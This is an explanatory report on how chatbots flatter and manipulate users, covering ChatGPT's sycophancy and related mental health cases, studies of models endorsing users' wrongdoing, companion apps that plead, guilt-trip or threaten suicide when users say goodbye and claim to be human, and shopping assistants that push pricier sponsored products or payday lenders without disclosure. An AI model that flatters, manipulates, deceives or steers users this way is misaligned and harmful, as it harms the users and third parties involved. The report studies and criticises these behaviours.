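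Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and began discussing suicide with it in March. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose.

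His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The families' claims are still allegations, and a settlement would leave open whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, just as the Amazon settlement left many questions unanswered.

The cases are strong evidence that ChatGPT gave some vulnerable people dangerous replies. It is much less clear how many of the crises it caused. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have become ill anyway, and people who are becoming ill may use a chatbot more. Journalists hear about the cases that families notice and report, so their count could miss many others. The brief April update can't explain crises that began before it, including Raine's, although earlier sycophantic versions might have contributed.

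OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has the same difficulty. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use it more.

OpenAI's A/B tests offered a better way to investigate cause. Suppose 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and a new version raises this to 0.105%. If software could identify these signs reliably, a test with about 110,000 users in each group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

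OpenAI estimated the 0.07% figure, equivalent to about 560,000 people, from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. A further 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Altman described the people at risk as "a very small percentage". Some mental health professionals thought OpenAI might be understating the problem, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI and tested its technology on questions about suicide and eating disorders, said some of the harm had been foreseen.

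### Measuring flattery in 11 models

Sycophancy is harder to measure in personal advice than in quiz questions, because there may be no correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

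- 3,027 requests for advice, which they compared with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community's verdict was that they were;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature.

The models endorsed the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes and 47% of the harmful cases. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they did so 49% more often than people across the advice requests and disputes, a widely quoted figure that is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time and people 39%, so the models were more than twice as likely to agree. In the Reddit disputes, the human figure was zero because the researchers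 had selected posts that the community condemned. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the baseline.

GPT-4o sorted the replies to the advice requests and harmful statements. Two trained annotators mostly agreed with it about clear approval and disapproval, but nobody could reliably separate implied approval from neutrality. The researchers therefore left replies without a clear position out of their main results, including at least 57% of each model's replies to advice requests. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts, from which one can also calculate endorsements as a share of all classified replies:

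| Source of reply | Advice: share of clear replies | Advice: share of all replies | Harmful conduct: share of clear replies | Harmful conduct: share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.1% | 12.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 19.4% | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 39.3% | 56.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 18.3% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6% | 27.6% | 25.3% | 9.1% |

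GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on some measures but not others. It endorsed harmful conduct much less often, usually taking no clear position instead. On ordinary advice, it took a position more often than GPT-4o and was just as likely to agree with the user when it did. Some of that agreement may have been deserved, since many people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong. The GPT-4o in this table is the November 2024 version, so the model was already very agreeable months before the April update.

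All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to chatbots in late 2026. The method can be reused, although its human verdicts mainly reflect American norms. An auditor could also do without human verdicts by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells both people they were right, it has probably flattered at least one of them.

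### Why people preferred the flattering answers

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affected 2,405 people in three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves as a Reddit poster whom other users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

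The table compares people who got the supportive replies with those who got the critical ones:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

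The other experiment with imagined disputes, which had 801 participants, gave similar results. It also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but the supportive reply influenced their judgement about equally either way, so an "AI-generated" label would probably not protect users. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

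The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the study had no neutral chatbot and the critical one had instructions to find the user at fault whatever the facts. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants may have marked the critical chatbot down for being unfair. A fair middle condition is difficult to design, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The study also measured participants' intentions right after they saw the replies, and someone who feels wronged then may well apologise a few days later.

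Even so, the experiment reproduces the April update's central problem under much better controls. The replies that made people less willing to repair a relationship also received higher ratings.

### What a satisfaction score leaves out

A product manager who saw only the last three rows of that table would choose the flattering chatbot. A bigger A/B test would make the manager more confident in that choice, because it would measure people's preferences more precisely and nothing else.

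Asking users to watch for flattery is unlikely to solve this. According to Stanford University, participants considered the supportive and critical chatbots equally objective. The models rarely said outright that users were right, and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When a user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

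The girlfriend can't rate that answer. In a dispute, much of the harm from bad advice falls on someone outside the conversation, so satisfaction scores miss it even if every user rates carefully and honestly. The ratings are still worth collecting because they reveal wrong answers and broken features that testers overlook. But they need to be paired with a metric that flattery would worsen, such as how often the model sides with users whom independent readers judge to be in the wrong.

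### OpenAI's stated aims and the return to warmth

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It said that less time in the product often means the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. After the April update, it had also changed how it used feedback, and it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

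These are sensible aims, and more specific than most companies' statements about engagement. But OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Employees say the April model did well on daily returns, and Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. The return rate is worth tracking, but it could rise either because ChatGPT is more useful or because it flatters users more.

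GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. Both tests concentrated on people in distress, where GPT-5 probably improved most, so they don't contradict the high rate of agreement with everyday advice-seekers that Cheng and colleagues found.

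Some users disliked the safer model, which they found cold. Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. That month, Turley warned staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

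## Companion apps: messages that keep users from leaving

Companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to grow when people use the app more. When a chatbot praises a user's plan, it can be hard to tell whether the praise is flattery, because the plan may be good. The chatbot's reply to a user who types "I'm going to head off now" is much easier to judge, because the user wants to leave and a company that tracks time spent would like them to stay.

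*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded to goodbyes and ran experiments on how such replies affect people. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) interviewed young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Both studies found chatbots that pleaded with users to stay, but neither had access to the company records that might explain why the chatbots did this.

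### How often users say goodbye

People can close an app without saying anything, so De Freitas and colleagues first checked how often users say goodbye. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations with a companion from an earlier study of loneliness.

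More than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell. The researchers concluded that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. That is plausible, but a longer conversation also gives any of the 60 farewell expressions more chances to appear. Most conversations overall contained no farewell, so an auditor who tests only goodbyes will miss other ways of keeping users, such as notifications that prompt them to return.

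### What six apps replied

For the main audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a fixed list, and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats would not affect the result. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", although GPT-4o sent them all.

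Two of the authors read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and sorted the replies into them. They agreed almost every time, and they analysed only the replies on which they agreed. The results were:

| App | Showed ads | Sold paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
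| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. In their closing discussion, De Freitas and colleagues say "nearly half", which is too high by either average.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation that focuses on mental health, and the researchers had predicted that it would not manipulate users. None of its 200 replies were manipulative, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The result shows that a companion app can say goodbye politely, but one app isn't enough to show that the business model is the reason. Among the other five apps, Chai showed ads and had the lowest rate, so advertising doesn't predict the results well.

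The manipulative replies used these tactics:

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer to a question | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Describes physically stopping the user, or refuses permission to go | 13.4% |
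| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. At least 246 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative even excluding those whose only tactic was premature exit. This is the mildest category, and some readers will object to counting it because a friendly host might also say "You're leaving already?"

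The rates for individual apps are less reliable. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character's persona affects how it says goodbye. They also tested the apps in 2025, and companies can change their models at any time.

### What the replies did to users

De Freitas and colleagues next built their own companion, Jessie, using GPT-4. After chatting with Jessie for 15 minutes, 1,161 adults each chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten minutes. They received 17 cents for each extra minute, but the researchers did not tell them this in advance.

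In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read a single exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0* |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
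| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9* |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

*Not significantly different from the neutral farewell.

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The researchers' headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, counts messages, and it is so large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost none. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds. This is trivial for one user, but if real users responded in the same way, an app with a million farewells a day would gain almost 23,000 hours of use a day.

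The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Its comparison with the neutral farewell was also the least fair, because the farewell closed the conversation while this reply invited a question that most polite people would ask. A third version in which Jessie asked something harmless, such as whether the user wanted a reminder tomorrow, would have shown how much of the effect came from the teasing. The participants had also been instructed to say goodbye, and someone with a real reason to leave, such as a bus to catch, may be harder to delay.

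### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers asked participants how they had felt when Jessie replied, and checked which feelings could statistically account for the longer chats. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" message led people to stay longer and write more messages and words. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they were sending quick retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

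The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the curiosity explanation. The "one more thing" message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. The message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on the user being attached to the chatbot.

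The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, which a dashboard would still record as engagement. Many were polite (43%), and some comforted the chatbot or offered to come back later. Others were less gentle, and one told it, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

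### Which tactics cost the company users

The last column of the table suggests that crude manipulation hurts the company. People who read the messages about restraint or emotional neglect were much more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. One participant in the Jessie experiment had already posted the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit, where others called it "clingy".

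People rated the "one more thing" message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but unlike the pleading messages, it did not make them more likely to want to quit the app. If these intentions predict behaviour, a company that tests different goodbyes and tracks both session length and cancellations would drop the pleading messages and keep the "one more thing" message. Cancellations are therefore a poor counter-metric for this kind of manipulation. A better one would be how often users repeat that they want to end the conversation.

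The researchers measured participants' intentions after they imagined receiving a single message. Someone who sees "one more thing" every night may tire of it or stop noticing it, and only a long trial with real users could show which.

### Young adults who dated chatbots

Chen and Hiniker studied what happens over months. They recruited 16 people from seven countries, mostly through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote. All had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. The researchers interviewed each person for about an hour, then invited them to share screenshots in response to 13 prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. Thirteen people shared screenshots.

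From this material the researchers define "relationship-based deceptive patterns". These are interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The category includes older tricks that shame people for declining an offer, such as Amazon's link for refusing "fast, free shipping". Chen and Hiniker group the companions' behaviour under three headings:

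- Manufacturing intimacy: one companion proposed to a user, and others claimed to be real.
- Fostering co-dependency: one man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved.
- Violating boundaries: companions made jealous accusations, and some returned to sexual talk after users had told them to stop.

In the most serious case, a 21-year-old woman tried to end her relationship with a Character.ai companion, and it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She said the message scared her, although she knew the companion was not a real person. Another user's companion blocked her whenever they argued. She used up her free daily messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more.

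These accounts are good evidence that such things happen, but they don't show how often. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and everyone chose which excerpts to share. Several valued their companions. One user, who is autistic, said that talking to a companion that claimed to be autistic too helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

### Designed, learned or copied

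Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". De Freitas and colleagues use similar language, although they acknowledge that the origin of the behaviour is still an open question. There are at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different records:

- The company asked for it. The system prompt, or the guidelines for people who rate the chatbot's replies, would mention goodbyes or keeping users in the chat.
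- Training rewarded it. The behaviour would become more common as the company trained the model on session length, return visits or users' ratings.
- The model copied it from human writing. Lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay, so the model would do the same before the company had trained it on any engagement data.
- A user wrote it into the character. On platforms where users create characters, the description might call for a jealous or unstable partner.

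The evidence so far fits several of these explanations. A user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, so it could have made the threat without anyone at Character.ai planning it. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which also suggests that chatbots can produce clinging messages without a companion company designing them to. Training is a plausible cause too, because Williams and colleagues showed that models can learn to manipulate users from simulated users' approval, and Meta has trained its AI characters to increase engagement.

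An auditor with internal access could separate these causes by repeating the farewell test on successive versions of the system. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original model responds manipulatively to 20% of farewells when it plays a plain character, and that this rises to 45% after engagement training and 50% when the company's system prompt is added. Training would then account for most of the increase. Repeating the test with popular user-written characters would show how much they add.

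The origin of the behaviour matters much less if A/B tests or user complaints show that the company knew its chatbot pleaded with departing users and let it continue because sessions were longer. Amazon did much the same when it went back to its confusing sign-up page.

### Washington's HB 2225 and its critics

On 24 March 2026, Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, signed HB 2225, a law on chatbot transparency and safety that targets "manipulative engagement techniques". Loring (2026), in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, explains that these techniques include mimicking romantic relationships with minors, and that the law gives people a private right of action, which lets them sue a company without waiting for a regulator. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah have enacted similar measures.

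American regulators had already acted against companies that exploit people's hopes of romance. Chen and Hiniker cite the dating company Match Group, which used messages such as "someone likes you" to sell subscriptions and became subject to a permanent FTC order. That case concerned deceptive advertising, but a chatbot that begs a user to stay may not make any factual claim, so a rule against manipulation could cover conduct that a rule against deception would not.

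The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, is sceptical of the wider set of nearly 100 state chatbot bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a clear need for regulation, but argues that many bills rely on "nebulous" definitions of harm and an unhelpful story about online addiction. She favours parental controls, safeguards aimed at documented harms, and more research.

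Her criticism of the addiction story has some merit here. De Freitas and colleagues found that people delayed leaving a single conversation by up to 82 seconds. They did not find compulsive use, and they list lasting psychological harm as a question for future work. Their experiments and Chen and Hiniker's interviews also involved adults, so neither study directly supports a rule about minors. Teenagers may well be more vulnerable, but researchers still need to measure this.

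The complaint about vague definitions is easier to answer. A legislature could forbid chatbots from responding to a clear goodbye with appeals to guilt, threats or teasers, and an inspector could use a few hundred test conversations to check compliance. The rule would apply whether or not the company designed the behaviour. Users would lose very little, since those who want to keep talking could still do so.

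### Character.ai's bankruptcy

Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it found no buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Early in 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

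The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, partly because computing power is expensive. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports about 12 million active users, while the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports more than 20 million a month. The loss was therefore between 40 and 75 cents per user per month. Because every reply costs money to produce, longer conversations are profitable only if they bring in enough advertising or persuade enough people to subscribe.

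Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform and would keep it running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the bid was worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and that a judge still had to approve the sale at a hearing set for 7 December. That November, Phillips asked chatbots on Character.ai, Nomi, Kindroid and Nastia whether they were human, and at least one on each platform said that it was (*The Ticker Tape*).

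Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what’s left of its brand* reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the auction because they feared a buyer could misuse sensitive user data. Character.ai, which in 2025 had banned teenagers from chatting with its bots, said it would not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. That protects children's privacy, but investigators also need the company's old instructions, training records and test results to learn why its chatbots discouraged users from leaving. Most of those records could be preserved without giving the new owner any child's conversations.

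## Shopping assistants and advertising in chatbots

Companion apps gain when users keep talking, while shopping assistants are usually judged on whether users buy. These assistants answer questions about products and recommend some of them, and a few can complete the purchase. The danger to the customer depends on who runs the assistant and who pays for it:

| Arrangement | Example | Whom it serves | Who pays |
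|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's assistant | A chatbot on a department store's website | The store, and the shopper where good advice also sells | The store, out of its sales |
| General chatbot with adverts or commission | The free version of ChatGPT | The user, but advertisers are also customers | Advertisers, or sellers who pay commission |
| Buyer's agent | Software that compares products and picks one for its user | The buyer, although sellers write much of what it reads | The buyer, if the agent takes no money from sellers |

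A single product can combine these roles. *Ads are coming to ChatGPT conversations* (Duffy, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from retailers such as Walmart and Etsy inside ChatGPT.

### Macy's and the 400% figure

In March 2026 the American department store chain Macy's opened Ask Macy's, an assistant built on Google's Gemini models, to all its online customers. It had first tested it on about half of its website's visitors. People who used the assistant spent 400% more than people who did not, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in Shibu (2026), *Macy's Debuted a New Tool*. ZDNet Korea's *챗봇 쓰면 지출 4.7배↑"…메이시스 데이터 공개* reports that they spent about 4.75 times as much, which would be 375% more.

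Loring cites the figure as evidence that chatbots are lucrative, but it doesn't show that Ask Macy's raised sales, because shoppers decided for themselves whether to use the assistant. Suppose 120,000 people visit a shop's website. Of these, 10,000 have come to buy something and spend $100 each, and the other 110,000 are browsing and spend nothing. Half of the buyers (5,000) and 15,000 of the others try the assistant, and it changes nobody's behaviour. The 20,000 users spend $25 each on average and the 100,000 non-users spend $5, so users spend 400% more.

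Max Magni, Macy's chief customer and digital officer, acknowledged that assistant users may spend more because they want a specific item, such as shoes for an event. Other retailers publish similar comparisons. *Williams-Sonoma AI assistants drive customer engagement — and conversions* (Doerer, 2026) reports that users of the home furnishings retailer's assistant buy at three times the rate of other customers. Digiday's *Michaels claims Google-powered AI assistant doubles conversion rate of traditional search* reports the craft chain's claim that assistant users buy at more than double the rate of people who use ordinary search. Michaels says people who use search tend to want a single item, while assistant users are often planning a whole project. Either difference in what shoppers want could affect spending even if the assistant had no effect.

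Macy's later results also make it unlikely that the assistant caused most of the gap. If one online customer in ten had used it and it had made them spend five times as much, online sales would have risen by 40%. Online sales were 31% of the company's total, so total sales would have grown by about 10%. But comparable sales at Macy's own stores and website rose by 1.1% in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Zacks Equity Research's *Macy's Extends Its AI Shopping Assistant From Online to In-Store Teams*. A fivefold effect would be plausible only if very few customers used the assistant, or if other sales were falling sharply.

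Even if the assistant did cause the extra spending, the figure doesn't show whether that harmed customers. A customer might have found a dress she loves or been talked into shoes she will never wear.

### A randomised comparison with returns and regret

The retailer could instead run an A/B test of the assistant, as Amazon did with its sign-up pages. It should compare everyone who was offered the assistant, including people who ignored the offer, with everyone who was not. Leaving those people out would bias the comparison again, because keen buyers would be more common among the assistant's users.

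The retailer should follow each purchase through the return period, and ask a random sample of buyers a month later whether they would buy the item again at the same price. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Per 1,000 visitors | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 80 | 95 |
| Returned | 12 | 18 |
| Kept but regretted a month later | 8 | 17 |
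| Kept and not regretted | 60 | 60 |

Purchases rise by 19%, but the number of purchases customers are happy to keep does not change. The comparison has to be per visitor rather than per buyer because the assistant may change who buys.

Returns and reported regret are both imperfect measures. Some people order two sizes intending to return one, while others keep a bad purchase because returning it is a nuisance. Regret surveys miss people who don't reply. Random assignment helps with both problems, provided the assistant doesn't also change how people return goods or answer surveys. About 6,000 visitors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference in purchases, so cost shouldn't stop a large retailer from running the test. If Macy's chose the visitors for its trial at random, it may already have most of the data it needs.

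### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the free version or the cheap Go subscription see them, although free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, the programme had reached 89 countries (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026) and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

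In February 2026 Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot Claude free of adverts, and the head of Google DeepMind had recently said there were no plans for adverts in Gemini, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*.

OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer. When it began testing adverts, it excluded them from conversations near subjects such as health and politics, and from accounts whose users it believed to be under 18. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not the conversations. Sam Altman promised that the company would not "accept money" to influence answers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026).

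The software that selects ChatGPT's adverts runs separately from the software that writes its replies, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI says the adverts do not influence the replies. The advert software converts the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching adverts, and a language model also reads the chat and nominates candidates. The system then auctions the placements, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

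This separation is valuable, but it doesn't remove the incentive. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so OpenAI has a reason to want conversations that lead to them. OpenAI also trains the model that writes the answers. A company could keep that model separate from its ad system and still train it to prolong conversations about shopping. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

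The company has also reported that adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. This is weak evidence that adverts don't influence answers, because people may trust a biased answer if they don't notice the bias. An outsider could learn more by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without adverts, and counting how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. But if training had biased the model itself, both sets of accounts would get the same biased answers, so the outsider would also need to check whether a company's products appear more often after it starts advertising, compared with those of similar companies that don't advertise.

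### Models with a sponsor in their instructions

A developer or website can also tell a model about sponsors in its system prompt, an arrangement OpenAI says it avoids. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models this way. According to a summary by the marketing firm Goodie, 18 of them recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice the price. The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

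*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The system prompt set each model up as an assistant on a flight-booking site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

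In a second test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline. In a third, the user was in financial distress and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. Each model had 100 trials per test:

| Outcome | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Raised the sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | 42% | 45% |
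| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when raising it | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 95.8% | 100% |

El and Zou had to train their models to win simulated customers, but here a few sentences of instruction were enough.

The figures for concealment are much less certain than those for recommendations. With GPT-4o as the judge, 33% of all the open-weight models' replies in the second test contained undisclosed sponsorship. With an open-weight judge, the figure for the same replies was only 5%. Estimates of how often the models recommended the sponsored flight also varied by judge, from 47% to 71%, and the 46.9% in the table is the lowest of the three. For payday lenders, the researchers searched for names and phrases, a method that would count a warning against a lender as promotion. They put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few to establish such a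 low rate.

Raising the sponsor's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. The user's wealth had a much larger effect. The model recommended the more expensive flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and to about 90% of users with $200,000. But poorer customers don't always fare better, since Jiang and colleagues found that models used money trouble as leverage. How poorer customers fare may depend on whether the sponsor is selling a luxury or a way out of hardship.

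When the website told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. A request from the user worked better. When Maier and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. But the sentence told the model to choose on price, so the experiment doesn't show that a table alone would help. Such a request is also of little use to someone choosing a sofa or a doctor, where the cheapest is often not the best, or to someone who doesn't suspect that the assistant has a sponsor.

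### Persuading real shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people follow biased recommendations or ignore them. They had 2,012 American ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

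| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified what it had promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

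The last column is an average accuracy score, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The labels did not make a statistically significant difference to people's choices. Moving from search to chat had little effect by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. People were more likely to choose sponsored books when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, so a check for exaggerated praise could miss much of the steering. The 61.2% figure shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT's adverts if they work as OpenAI describes, because a labelled advert below a neutral answer is closer to the conditions in the first two rows.

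The researchers also tested how much people valued their choice by offering $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, people could decide again. In the three groups that had faced persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

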